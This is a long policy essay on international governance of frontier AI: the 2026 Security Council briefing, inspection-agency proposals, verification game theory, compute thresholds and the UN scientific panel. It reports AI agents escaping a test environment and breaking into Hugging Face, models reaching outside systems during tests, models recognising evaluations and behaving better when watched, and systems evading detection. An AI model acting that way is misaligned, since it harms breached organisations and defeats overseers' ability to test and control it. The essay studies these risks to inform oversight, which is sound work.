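Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on 23 September 2026, along with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. France had called the meeting, which was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI and followed a summer of security incidents involving the companies. Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, which counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' real systems during tests.

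Altman asked for common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping humans in charge. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, he wanted these so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also called for rapid reporting of incidents and for secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could warn each other. These proposals are milder than the authority he described in 2023, which could have inspected OpenAI and restricted its releases. The change may reflect what he thinks Washington would accept, since the United States might support a forum it leads but would almost certainly not support a UN inspectorate.

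Amodei suggested that the Council begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also proposed systems that let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, and common global tests for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) has the fullest account of the speech, and it mentions neither inspectors nor an agency. States could do the checking themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they inspected each other's missiles under late Cold War treaties. Still, verifying a commitment about frontier AI would require some access to developers or their data centres, so Amodei came closer to proposing inspection than Altman did.

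Bengio made the toughest demands on the companies. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe before they train it, and again before they release it. They should also carry liability insurance and report all security incidents. He wanted licences for frontier AI, as for medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. National regulators issue nearly all the licences in those fields, usually under standards agreed between governments. He called for international agreements to guarantee that AI is safe by design, but did not say who would issue the licences or check the agreements.

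None of the three asked the Council for an inspection agency, judging by the text of Bengio's speech and press accounts of the other two. Altman asked for standards and better communication, most of which an advisory body could provide. Amodei wanted verification but didn't say who would do it, and Bengio wanted licensing without saying at what level. American officials answered that they opposed a global regulator, which was more than the company leaders had requested that day.

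Other governments were more receptive. The day before the meeting, Canada and 19 other countries had issued a joint statement calling for stronger oversight of AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). At the meeting, the French foreign minister asked for an international framework to regulate the technology. His British counterpart said Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* reports.

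### Guterres's one-year deadline

Guterres went further two months later. On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to put "independent, credible oversight" in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN's own news report, carried in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), describes a more modest request, that states "begin discussions". It says he wanted the framework to include shared safety measures, testing approaches and basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for poorer countries to put all this into practice.

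Guterres told the Security Council the next day that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also reports that he asked for common methods to evaluate and verify risks. "Independent oversight" could mean an agency with its own inspectors, or it could equally mean private auditors whom each government accredits. The published accounts of these two speeches do not report a renewed call for the IAEA-style agency he favoured in 2023. He leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall to his successor, who may not feel bound by it.

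### An agency that certifies governments

Researchers have described what an agency might do in more detail than the companies or the UN have. In August 2023 Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and many co-authors proposed an International AI Organization for civilian AI. It would certify countries rather than companies or models. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would audit whether that country's rules and regulator met an agreed minimum standard.

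Any country could seek certification. If it failed or did not apply, certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included its AI, and could stop selling it specialised chips and other inputs. The organisation might require its members to impose both restrictions as a condition of their own certificates. A government that wanted to sell AI abroad would have a commercial reason to regulate the technology properly, even if it cared little about the risk.

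This resembles civil aviation more than nuclear safeguards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits national aviation authorities but cannot ground an airliner. However, the US aviation regulator assesses for itself whether foreign authorities meet ICAO's standards, and if an authority fails, the regulator stops that country's airlines from adding new services to the United States. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, similarly publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks warier of doing business there.

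Trager's scheme addresses part of the American complaint about consent, because a national regulator would still write and apply the rules that companies face. It also keeps foreign inspectors mostly in government offices and out of data centres. But it provides weaker assurance of compliance, since a country could have excellent laws and a well-staffed regulator while a secret government project broke the rules. The scheme also leaves out military AI. The import ban might be hard to apply too, because a customs officer can tell which airline a plane belongs to but not whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump.

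Some leaders have begun to talk about market access in similar terms. In a video message to the Barbados summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France said that developers should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before entering markets. According to allAfrica, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed the call. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted the ability to cut off a model in an emergency to be "a condition of the sale". Barbados alone could not impose that condition on a large American company, but a few dozen countries acting together might be able to.

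### An agreement to stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has warned about AI for more than two decades, published a far more demanding draft in November 2025. The draft is meant to prevent anyone from building AI far beyond human ability until people know how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to other states. Members would stop training more capable general-purpose models but could keep using existing ones.

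The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and accept monitoring. Further training of an existing model would have a lower ceiling of 10²³ operations, because it can add a good deal of capability with much less compute.

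To check this, members would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the standard Nvidia AI chip of 2023, and keep those chips in facilities that inspectors could monitor. This limit is far below the size of modern data centres, which contain hundreds of thousands of chips. A cluster under the limit would take a long time to do anything forbidden, unless its owner secretly linked it to others. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would reach the 10²² level in about 18 days and the 10²⁴ ban in about five years.

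The agreement would also ban research that brings such AI closer or makes the rules harder to verify. Inspectors could visit a suspected site at short notice. Members could act against a project that broke the rules, and the draft does not exclude force as a last resort.

The drafters acknowledge that under the agreement the world would give up some useful AI, the United States would lose its lead and verification could leak secrets. They offer the agreement as an end point to be reached in stages, and do not expect governments to adopt it soon. It would give the strongest protection of any scheme described here if the danger is as great as they believe, but if they are wrong, stopping a large part of a promising science would be among the worst mistakes governments have ever made together. The research ban is also the part least like the IAEA, which inspects uranium and plutonium but does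 not decide what physicists may study.

### A club with something to offer

Altman's July 2026 proposal for a forum is much less complete, but it is probably the strongest recent proposal politically, because it starts from the country with most of the leading models and offers AI to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Governments, independent technical experts and others would take part. If OpenAI's suggestion from May still stands, China would be a member.

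The IAEA made a similar bargain in 1957, offering help with reactors in return for inspection. Many countries that will never train a frontier model would like reliable and affordable access to one. The forum could withdraw that access from countries that broke the rules, without needing sanctions or a vote in the Security Council.

Altman has not said at what point a model would come under the forum's rules, or whether anybody would inspect it. The offer would also be least attractive to countries able to build rivals to American AI, which an agency for frontier AI most needs to include because the dangerous projects would be there. China has its own models, and anyone can download several of the best ones. The forum would bind countries that relied on American AI, but those with rival models could ignore it. Washington opposes new AI institutions, presumably including one that it would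 lead.

### Why restraint might need inspectors

All these proposals rest on the same argument. A dangerous model in one country can harm people in others, because it can attack foreign computers or help somebody make a disease that spreads. Every country would gain if all of them developed AI more carefully. But each developer fears that if it slows down, a less careful rival will overtake it, and it will have given up its lead without making anyone safer.

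Anthropic says a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and proof that "each can verify that the others have actually stopped". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, which includes this quotation, describes what the company wants as an extremely complex process of arms control.

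A simple example shows how much verification would help. Two countries, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race. The numbers below show how good the outcome is for each country, with A's first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If country B restrains its developers, country A scores 4 by doing the same and 5 by racing. If B races, A scores 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and score 2, although both would have scored 4 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does not solve it, because each country would still gain by secretly breaking the promise.

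Now suppose the two countries sign an agreement and let inspectors in. A country that cheats while the other keeps its word still scores 5 if nobody notices, but only 1 if the inspectors catch it. If the chance of being caught is *p*, the cheat can expect a score of 5 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*, or 5 − 4*p*. Keeping the agreement gives 4, which is better than cheating when *p* is greater than one quarter.

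A calculating government would cheat if the chance of detection were one in ten, which gives cheating an expected payoff of 4.6, but not if it were one in two, which lowers the payoff to 3. Inspectors can therefore miss most violations and still deter them, if a country that gets caught loses a lot. This is the best reply to people who dismiss inspection because it could never be perfect.

However, the result depends heavily on the numbers. The required chance of detection is the extra reward for cheating successfully, divided by the difference in payoff between getting away with it and getting caught. Here that is 1 divided by 4. If sole possession of the most powerful AI were worth 10 instead of 5, the required chance would rise to 6 divided by 9, or two-thirds. A country that expected AI to give it lasting military dominance would need to be almost certain of getting caught to be deterred.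 Inspection therefore works worst when the winner of the race takes nearly everything, which is the situation that most worries its advocates.

Punishment is not strictly necessary. If the only consequence of getting caught is that the other country starts racing too, the cheat ends up with a payoff of 2 and the required chance of detection is one-third. This assumes that the inspectors find out early enough for the other country to catch up. But cheating on this scale takes months, which gives inspectors several chances to find it. Even if each inspection has only a one in ten chance of finding a secret project, four independent inspections would find it about 34 per cent of the time.

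### What the two-country model leaves out

The model assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent country. If they did so one time in ten, and the accused country suffered as much as a guilty one, keeping the agreement would be worth only 3.7. The chance of catching a real cheat would then have to exceed about a third. The model also leaves out the expense of inspections and the harm from any trade or military secrets that leak.

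The model treats the two countries as equals who begin at the same moment, but the United States is ahead and has more to gain from continuing and more to lose from stopping. One side also has to go first, and the Americans and Soviets could not agree in 1946 on which it should be. Even good inspection does not make restraint safe for a country that expects the other to race anyway, since by holding back it would score 0 instead of 2. Inspectors can sustain an agreement once both sides believe in it, but they cannot create that belief by themselves.

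The AI race has more than two participants, and most of those training models are companies. A national law can end a race between two developers in California without a treaty, so the argument for an agency applies to races between countries. A third country that stayed outside an agreement could undermine it, and agreements become harder to keep as more countries and companies become able to train frontier models.

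Bengio disputes whether the companies face this dilemma. He told the Security Council that the race "is not a law of nature" and that the companies can slow down whenever they choose. Altman partly agreed. He said OpenAI did not feel locked into a race that forced it to act rashly, and that it had slowed down before on its own. But ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models in the week after they called for a slower pace. They may have held back something more dangerous at the same time, but outsiders had no way to know, and neither would a rival deciding whether to slow down.

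If Bengio is right that everybody loses the race, then the table's score of 5 for racing alone is too high. Suppose it is only 3, because a country that wins may lose control of what it builds. Each country would then prefer to hold back as long as the other did, since 4 is better than 3. They could still end up racing out of fear, because holding back alone would score 0. Inspectors would have an easier job in this version, because neither country would have a reason to cheat and each would only need reassurance that the other was holding back.

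The US government would change a different number in the table. If faster AI brings new medicines and economic growth and the dangers are manageable, two countries that race might each score more than two that hold back. An agency would then only make both countries poorer. Most of the disagreement with Washington is about whether racing would leave both countries better off, not about inspectors. Advocates of an agency cannot settle this with game theory, because the numbers in the table depend on a prior judgment of how dangerous a race would be.

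### Would an agency concentrate power?

The American fear of central control is most justified for an agency that held the most capable models or decided who could train them, because whoever took control of it would have no competitor. The Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 would have had that kind of power over nuclear technology.

The objection is much weaker against an agency that only inspects. The IAEA has no reactors or weapons to misuse. AI inspectors would need to know where large groups of chips are and roughly what they are doing, but would not need copies of the models or the power to choose who builds new ones. A list of every large data centre and its security arrangements would still interest any intelligence service, and some inspectors would probably be spies. Under nuclear safeguards, a state can refuse an individual inspector, which offers some protection but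 also lets a dishonest state delay inspections.

Power is also becoming concentrated without an agency. Guterres said in Barbados that it was moving from states "to a small number of companies and persons". Altman likewise says in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) that companies in San Francisco cannot make the most important decisions alone. The institute that drafted the agreement to stop accepts that its plan would create some ways for authoritarian control to arise, but judges that the present course creates more. The institute might be right, but the comparison is hard to make because an international agency with a monopoly could be harder to dismantle than a company that faces competitors, courts and its own government.

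Delangue gave the Council a different answer, saying that the greatest danger was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted wider use of open-source tools, which anyone can download and adapt, and suggested making companies share full records of what their AI agents did. The records would help inspectors, but open models would make their work harder because nobody can inspect every computer that might hold a copy. If many people hold powerful AI, the world is safer from a single tyrant but less safe from a single terrorist, and an inspection agency can do much more about the people who train large models than about those who download them.

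The other half of the objection is that today's leading companies might welcome rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Altman told the Council that standards should not lock in incumbents and should support both open and closed developers. His own forum could still lock in incumbents if the companies that supply its AI also helped write the conditions for getting it. A new developer in Brazil or India would then depend on its competitors' approval.

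A high compute threshold for inspection would exempt most newcomers, but the draft agreement to stop would cover anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's 2023 chips, including many universities and small firms. It would also restrict the leading developers, but they would keep their existing models, customers and data, and no newcomer could overtake them by building something better.

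## The argument that governments must understand AI before they regulate it

The value of an inspection agency depends on how dangerous frontier AI is, and governments have no agreed way to assess that. One response is to study AI first and regulate it later. In September 2026, Kratsios advised the Security Council that countries should build their own capacity to understand and use AI, which is consistent with this approach. Hürriyet Daily News reports that this included their own expertise and institutions. According to Anadolu Agency, he also wanted an open and collaborative AI ecosystem based on national infrastructure.

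Kratsios did not say that rules must wait until governments understand AI, though other American officials come close to that view without adopting it. In June Jacob Helberg of the State Department said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but he saw value in working with other countries on "the identification of real-world harms", such as cyberattacks and deepfakes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). In September Vice President Vance asked why AI companies wanted the government to regulate them, and called on Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would address the risks and keep the United States ahead of China, as IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) reports. Two weeks later the White House announced an executive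 order and an accord with the industry, and Vance praised its preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

The plainest statement of the argument came from Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, who asked in October 2023 how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". He said his government would first build the ability to evaluate AI models, and announced an AI Safety Institute to do it. The White House's AI Action Plan also says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and recommends more research and testing.

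People who say governments should understand AI before regulating it can mean that officials know too little about AI, that scientists cannot yet measure its risks, or that early rules will be wrong and hard to change. A government could solve any one of these problems and still have the other two.

### Do officials know enough?

Oliphant (2026) writes in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead* that AI models have developed so fast that the average member of Congress "likely had little idea what was going on". Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it closed the office in 1995. Government also recruits few specialists. According to Stanford University's AI Index, about two-thirds of people who finished AI doctorates in North America in 2021 went to companies, and less than 1% went to government.

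Governments make this worse by dividing their work among departments. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, discussed the Action Plan with Kratsios in *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*. The host said that departments deal with problems in "stovepipes" while AI "just cuts across everything", and called making policy for such a technology "the hardest thing a democracy does". The host concluded that the president's office has to lead, which is in tension with the American preference for leaving AI to the existing regulator in each sector.

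Legislators' ignorance of AI is a weak reason to delay a law. Few of them understand pharmacology or metal fatigue, yet they regulate medicines and aircraft. They set the goals, then give an agency the power and money to hire people who know the subject. Britain's AI Safety Institute recruited researchers from leading companies and universities, and about a year after its launch it was testing new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. A rich country can therefore fix a shortage of expertise fairly quickly if it pays enough. Many poorer countries cannot afford to, which is a reason for them to share evaluators.

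### Can anyone measure the risk?

Hiring experts does not help much if they lack good ways to test AI models. Evaluators try to measure what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, and how it tends to behave without exact instructions. They are much better at measuring capabilities than behaviour.

To test a capability, evaluators give the model suitable tools and a set of tasks, and count how many tasks it completes. Britain's institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, reported in December 2025 that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Its testers also found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. This took them ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another that came out six months later. A regulator could act on these measurements. But a capability test shows only the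 least a model can do, because a model that fails a task might have completed it with a better prompt or better tools.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model can complete half the time. In February 2026 it put the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, then a leading Anthropic model, at about 14.5 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. METR warned that the model had nearly exhausted its set of tasks. If a law had imposed extra duties on any model that could do 24-hour tasks, nobody could have said whether it covered Claude Opus 4.6. Later models are more capable, and so harder to measure with the same tasks.

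Measuring behaviour is harder because a model may detect that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 records of interactions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. Apollo Research, a British company that tests models for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the model's output so often mentioned that it seemed to be in a test. The company had found no new signs of serious misbehaviour, but did not think it could learn much from the tests.

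Anthropic investigated whether the good behaviour of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, depended on its recognising that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the patterns inside the model that seemed to represent the idea of being in a test, its behaviour got worse in some of the tests. Some of the good behaviour therefore depended on recognising the test, and a regulator who had relied on the ordinary result would have been too optimistic. The experiment also shows that researchers who can look inside a model can partly correct for its awareness of being tested.

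Testing has risks of its own, so an inspector cannot simply run the most dangerous test available. The escape from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 and Anthropic's four incidents all happened during evaluations. Xinhua reports that Bengio told the Security Council that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection.

All this is a strong objection to licensing, at least for now. A licence that depends on a safety test is only as reliable as the test, and a pass might create false confidence. The objection is much weaker against a duty to declare a large data centre or report a break-in, because neither requires a theory of how the model behaves. It is also a poor reason to worry less about AI, since evaluators who lack reliable tests cannot show whether a model is safe or dangerous.

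### Compute thresholds and other early rules

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, is a good test case for the worry that early rules fix the wrong things in place. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. When negotiators agreed on this threshold in December 2023, GPT-4 was one of very few models above it. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30, so a threshold meant for the most advanced models also covered models well behind them.

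The threshold also missed a model that mattered. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which used 37 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training) to process each piece of text. It trained on 14.8 trillion pieces. The usual estimate allows six operations per parameter for each piece of text:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

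That is a third of the EU's threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which added a modest amount of further training to the same base and rivalled o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model, on several tests. Models of this kind also use much compute while working out an answer, which a training threshold does not count.

The drafters foresaw some of this. The European Commission can change the threshold or add other indicators without a new law, and it can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. The threshold became outdated, but the Act lets officials correct it. Whether they do so in time depends on how well they administer the Act, which is a smaller problem than a bad law they cannot change.

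The American threshold did not lock anything in. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Grok 3, one of the first models that outside researchers estimated to be above the threshold, came out the following month.

International rules are much harder to change. The IAEA still uses its provisional "significant quantities" from 1977. In 1999 its members approved an amendment to the Statute that would enlarge the Board of Governors, but too few have ratified it to reach the two-thirds required for it to take effect. An AI treaty with a compute threshold in its main text could be just as hard to amend, and the threshold would be out of date within two or three years. The drafters could instead put the number in an annex that the agency's board can revise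 by vote. However, American officials fear that a board with that power could also extend the agency's reach without asking national legislatures again.

Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026) reports that Vance likened the excitement over AI, and the attempts to regulate it, to governments' reaction to the pandemic. He has a point about early mistakes. In 2020 health authorities emphasised droplets and contaminated surfaces, and many took a year or more to give proper weight to airborne spread. But Britain's official inquiry reported in 2025 that, according to modelling, a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. When a danger grows exponentially, a government may have to act before it understands the danger well, and then admit its errors quickly.

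### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a researcher at the University of Aston, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, governments can change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, the technology has spread so widely, and so much else depends on it, that changing it has become "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming".

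Leaded petrol is one of the clearest cases. Companies began selling it in 1923, and within two years public-health scientists were warning about the lead, though they could not prove that small amounts in the air did harm. By the time the evidence was overwhelming, car makers had designed engines around leaded fuel and oil companies had built refineries to make it. The United States began phasing it out in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles only in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

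Frontier AI only partly fits the pattern. Companies replace their models every few months, so no single model is as hard to remove as a fuel. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and businesses are quickly reorganising around AI. Investment in data centres also means that many people would lose money if governments restricted the technology. If governments wait for better evidence, they will probably find it harder to act once they have it.

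Collingridge thought that governments, since they cannot avoid ignorance, should prefer decisions that let them discover a mistake soon and correct it easily, rather than always act early. This advice applies to rules as well as technologies, because an early rule can also have unforeseen effects and gain defenders, including companies that have already paid to comply with it.

### What waiting costs

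A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to wait. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a technology is dangerous. An early rule costs 10, whether or not the danger is real, and prevents all the harm. A later rule, designed with better knowledge, costs only 4, and the government needs it only if the technology turns out to be dangerous. But the harm may come before the later rule does. Call the chance of that *q*, assuming that the technology is dangerous, and the size of the harm *H*. The expected cost of waiting is then:

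0.1 × [*q* × *H* + (1 − *q*) × 4]

If the harm is 100, the loss from waiting is 0.4 + 9.6*q*, where *q* is the probability that the harm comes first. Even if the harm is certain to come first, the loss is 10, the same as from acting early. So waiting is never worse, and it usually leads to a much smaller loss.

If the harm is 1,000, the expected loss from waiting is 0.4 + 99.6*q*, where *q* is the probability that a later rule would come too late. Acting early is then better once *q* exceeds about 10 per cent, even though the technology is no more likely to be dangerous than before.

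However, an early rule written in ignorance may work poorly. Suppose it prevents only half the harm and the government never replaces it. If the technology is dangerous, it still causes a harm of 500, so the expected loss from acting early is 10 + 0.1 × 500, or 60. Waiting is now better unless *q* exceeds about 60 per cent. This is the most persuasive case for "understand first", since a bad rule that lasts can be worse than having no rule for a while.

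This result assumes that the government cannot correct its mistake. If it can replace the early rule with the better one when that is ready, at the usual cost of 4, the early rule only has to halve the harm in the meantime. Acting early is then better once *q* exceeds 20 per cent, rather than 60 per cent.

A government could also begin with a duty to report. Suppose this duty costs 1 and prevents no harm directly, but helps officials write the later rule sooner, which cuts *q*, the chance that the rule comes too late, from 30 per cent to 15. The table compares the choices when *q* starts at 30 per cent and the harm is 1,000.

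| What the government does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Waits for the later rule | 30.3 |
| Adopts an early rule that prevents all the harm | 10.0 |
| Adopts an early rule that prevents half the harm, and keeps it | 60.0 |
| Adopts an early rule that prevents half the harm, and later replaces it | 25.3 |
| Requires reports, and adopts the later rule sooner | 16.3 |

An early rule that worked perfectly would be best, but a government that does not understand the technology cannot count on writing one. Of the realistic choices, a reporting duty is best. It would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of being too late by only about one percentage point. If the harm were 100, it would need to lower that chance by more than ten points, so even a light duty may be wasteful when the danger is modest.

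Nobody knows the real numbers, and people who disagree about AI would choose very different ones. Someone who expects a catastrophe could make *H* so large that almost any early rule looks worthwhile, even a foolish one. Someone who expects great benefits from AI could raise the cost of the early rule from 10 to 50 to allow for the medicines and growth it would delay. Even a perfect early rule would then be worth adopting only if *q* were above about 50 per cent.

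### Learning by regulating

The argument for "understand first" depends on governments being able to learn about AI without regulating it, which is doubtful for frontier models because the companies have most of the evidence. An outsider who uses the public version of a model cannot switch off its safeguards, read all its reasoning or examine its internal workings. Anthropic suppressed its own model's awareness of tests, but a government evaluator could not have repeated that experiment without deep access to the model. Companies have given evaluators some access voluntarily, but they can withdraw it or offer too little time. A law that guaranteed access would regulate the companies, if lightly, before governments had gained the understanding that the access was meant to provide.

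Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that if governments insist on strong evidence before they act, a company can delay regulation by not looking for the evidence or not sharing it. They compared this with the tobacco industry's decades of calling for more research. They recommended that governments begin with rules that produce information, such as requirements to register models, document them and report incidents. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to the demand for evidence, took a similar view in *Science* the same year, writing that evidence should shape policy and that policy should in turn help produce evidence faster.

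Reporting duties avoid much of the lock-in problem because they do not restrict how developers build models. The main difficulty is deciding what companies must report. Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism, and Altman wanted a system to classify incidents quickly, according to Xinhua. Without a shared definition, a country whose companies report every minor fault would look more dangerous than one whose companies report nothing. Companies can also report only what somebody has noticed, and a rare catastrophe might have no smaller incidents before it. Still, regulators can learn a great deal from near misses like the break-in at Hugging Face, and they should not have to rely on a company's goodwill to hear about the next one.

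The speed of AI development makes AI hard both to study and to regulate. AI systems are "advancing faster than regulators can keep up", according to the Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. If companies release new models every two months, as Sacks told the G20, a study that takes 18 months will describe a model that is nine releases old. A detailed technical standard would take at least as long to write, so it would also be out of date by the time it was finished. It makes more sense to give developers duties that apply to whatever they release next, such as giving evaluators access, than to specify which test a particular model must pass.

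Altman applied "understand first" to the companies, telling the Council that they should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. That standard would be hard to meet, given the state of AI evaluation. Society does not usually ask for full understanding before it allows a product. Chemists sold aspirin for seven decades before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Drug regulators do not need to know how a medicine works, because trials can show that it helps more people than it harms. Frontier AI lacks a comparable trial, which would have to be one that the model cannot recognise as a test.

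Governments that choose to study first also need a way to decide when they have studied enough. Sunak's institute became one of the world's best evaluators, and in 2024 the next British government promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. California was quicker. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on frontier AI, objecting that it ignored the dangers of smaller models and was not based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. He asked a group of experts for advice, received their report the following June and signed a different law in September 2025. The new law kept the vetoed bill's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It relies on published safety plans and incident reports, and requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year.

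## The case for international bodies that only share best practice and build national expertise

Governments can help each other understand AI before they agree on how to regulate it. António Guterres said in July 2026 that "the world cannot govern what it cannot understand", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Kratsios, who rejects nearly everything else Guterres wants, also tells countries to build their own capacity to understand AI. An advisory body with no power to inspect or make binding rules could serve both men's purposes.

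The best reason to start with a body that only shares best practice and builds expertise is that its work stays useful whatever governments decide later. Officials who can test a model can use that skill to write a national law, staff an international inspectorate, or decide whether a hospital should buy the model. If frontier AI turns out to be less dangerous than Bengio fears, the country will have lost only the money it spent on salaries.

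Sharing is also cheap. The US government's AI testing institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Few countries could afford the British budget of roughly $80 million alone, but twenty could raise it by paying $4 million each. People nearly everywhere use the same few frontier models, so a weakness that testers find in one country matters in the others.

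Countries can share best practice and build national expertise without a treaty. The IAEA took years to negotiate, while two national institutes can start exchanging test methods as soon as their directors agree. The American objection about consent hardly applies either, because each legislature decides for itself what to do with the evidence.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They write a yearly report on non-military AI, which may inform policy but not prescribe it, and shorter briefs on urgent subjects. UN staff run the secretariat but have no say over the findings, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace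 Prize, co-chair the panel. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

In its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned above all that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel also described a dilemma much like Collingridge's, in which clear evidence may come too late for governments to use.

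On 21 September the panel published its first brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face. The panel found that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had occurred together outside a laboratory. The agents had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that let them. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

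The brief appeared about two months after the incident and two days before the Security Council met. By comparison, the UN climate panel takes six or seven years to produce each assessment, partly because governments review its drafts and approve its summaries. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the AI panel, but richer countries strongly opposed this, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Working faster means that the AI panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and that governments can easily disown findings they never approved.

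The panel's independence from companies is also in doubt, since four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the preliminary report's definition of AI leaves out the people who build and train it. The September brief was more direct, naming OpenAI in its title.

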